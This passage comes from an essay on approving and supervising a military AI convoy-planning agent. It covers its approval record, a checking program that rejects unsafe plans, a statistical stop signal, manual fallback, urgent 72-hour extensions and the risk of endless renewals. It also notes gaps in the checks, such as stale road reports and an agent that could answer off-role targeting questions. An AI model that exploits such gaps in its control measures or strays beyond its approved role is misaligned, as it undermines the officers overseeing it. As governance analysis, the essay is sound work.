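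| Permitted actions | Fill in a convoy plan form, without sending orders |
| Runtime rules | Open roads only, trucks within bridge weight limits, 25 per cent of fuel in reserve |
| Stop signal | Four rejected plans among the last 20, or no current road report |
| Fallback | Staff plan by hand with the ordinary route-finding program |
| Approved version | Model, software and data versions used in the tests |
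| Owner | The brigade's chief of logistics, by name |
| Expiry | Noon on 31 January 2027, or any change of model |

A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires some of the same information. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the armed services and agencies must set risk requirements for each AI capability's use, verify its performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards. They must also record the models and versions that developers use to write or test software. A similar record for the convoy planner would let a tester check whether the agent in use is the one that was approved.

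One morning, an explosion destroys a bridge on the usual route. Nobody predicted this, but the engineers mark the road closed in their next report, and the checking program rejects that day's plan. The agent then suggests a farm track. The program rejects that too, because the track isn't on the list.

The agent next suggests the southern road, which is 130 kilometres each way. The trucks carry enough fuel for 300 kilometres, or 225 after the reserve, so the 260-kilometre round trip fails too. Finally, it adds a fuel stop at a listed depot, and the plan passes.

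That makes three rejections, one short of the stop signal. If 2 per cent of the agent's plans are normally rejected, independently of each other, four or more rejections in 20 plans would occur less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If the rate rose to 30 per cent, they would occur about 89 per cent of the time. Rejections tend to cluster after a bridge closure, so the signal may stop an agent that is still working properly, and the staff then lose some time planning by hand.

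The supply officer still has to examine the plan. With the bridge gone, most traffic must use the southern road, and the enemy can guess that. The officer might send an escort or change the departure time, options the fuel calculation doesn't cover. The check could also miss a road closed five minutes before departure, because a report from an hour earlier would still count as current. The convoy's commander therefore needs a way to report a closed road and turn back.

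That afternoon, another officer asks the agent where to attack the enemy's supply trucks. Choosing targets is outside the agent's role, although it has information about the roads and its language model could probably write a convincing answer. The agent has no access to intelligence, its form has no space for a target, and it can't send an order. If the developers have given it an open text box, they also need software that refuses such requests, because an officer could copy a written answer into an attack plan.

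Convoy tests also can't show whether the agent can tell who is near an enemy truck. Moving artillery shells to a battery could still fall within the agent's role if the tables cover dangerous cargo. Choosing what the battery fires at requires a different approval and a legal review.

### An urgent extension

Suppose the brigade moves into a neighbouring district before the approval expires, and its commander wants to use the convoy planner that night. An urgent extension could change the approved area while keeping the planner's role, rules and fallback. The staff could test the planner overnight on 60 recorded journeys through the new district. If it made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 5 per cent, assuming the journeys were independent and resembled future ones.

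A senior officer could then approve the extension for 72 hours, with the staff checking every route against a new report from the engineers. The approval should list what remains untested, such as local bridge limits or operation under jamming. Renewal would require evidence from those three days, so the commander couldn't keep extending the approval by repeating that the need was urgent.

Existing procedures include parts of this arrangement. Under Directive 3000.09, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon's counter-drone directive also provides for interim approvals.

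These procedures can shorten the wait for a decision, but they don't supply the missing evidence. Even when an officer has a good reason to accept a risk, accepting it doesn't change how likely the system is to fail.

Patriot's history shows why an extension needs an end date. If the Army had approved the automatic mode for the 1991 war alone, it would at least have had to decide again before using it in 2003.

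### An undefined system under another name?

A critic could object that these measures let a system into service without a defined domain. A force that can't describe the conditions of use could approve the system for 30 days, add some rules and call the result controlled. It could then widen the area each week and renew the approval each month. After half a year, the system may be in use everywhere, even though no one has defined its domain.

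This is a serious objection to a targeting system. The system's most important harms are hard to write as runtime constraints, and a person with 20 seconds to approve each target may catch few mistakes. The convoy planner is easier to defend because its record excludes many uses and a program can check much of its work. The force still hasn't tested every combination of roads and weather, and has accepted some uncertainty in exchange for limits on what a mistake can do.

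Supporters can reply that refusing to field a system can also do harm. Auto GCAS saved 10 aircraft in just under six years, or between one and two a year. If it would have saved them at the same rate earlier, each year's delay after the 2010 tests may have led to the loss of one or two aircraft. But installing the system presumably took some of that time, and Auto GCAS had a clearly defined job, so the example is evidence that delay can do harm but weak support for fielding a system without a defined domain.

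The convoy-planning agent should be compared with what the staff would do without it. Suppose 4 per cent of hand-planned convoys arrive too late, compared with 2 per cent of those the agent plans. With 200 convoys a month, refusing the agent would mean about four more late deliveries each month, some of which might carry medical supplies. This calculation is less persuasive for strikes, because civilians bear much of the risk and the staff may never learn about some of the mistakes.

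Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber-policy official, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that suitable limits help armed forces keep using AI rather than slow its adoption. She adds that the limits must fit each mission and will often be policies, not technology. Her argument is plausible for the convoy planner, since a staff that can stop the agent and return to manual planning has less reason to refuse it at the start. But the owner must be willing to stop the agent, and the critic is right if the owner renews the approval every month without looking at new evidence.
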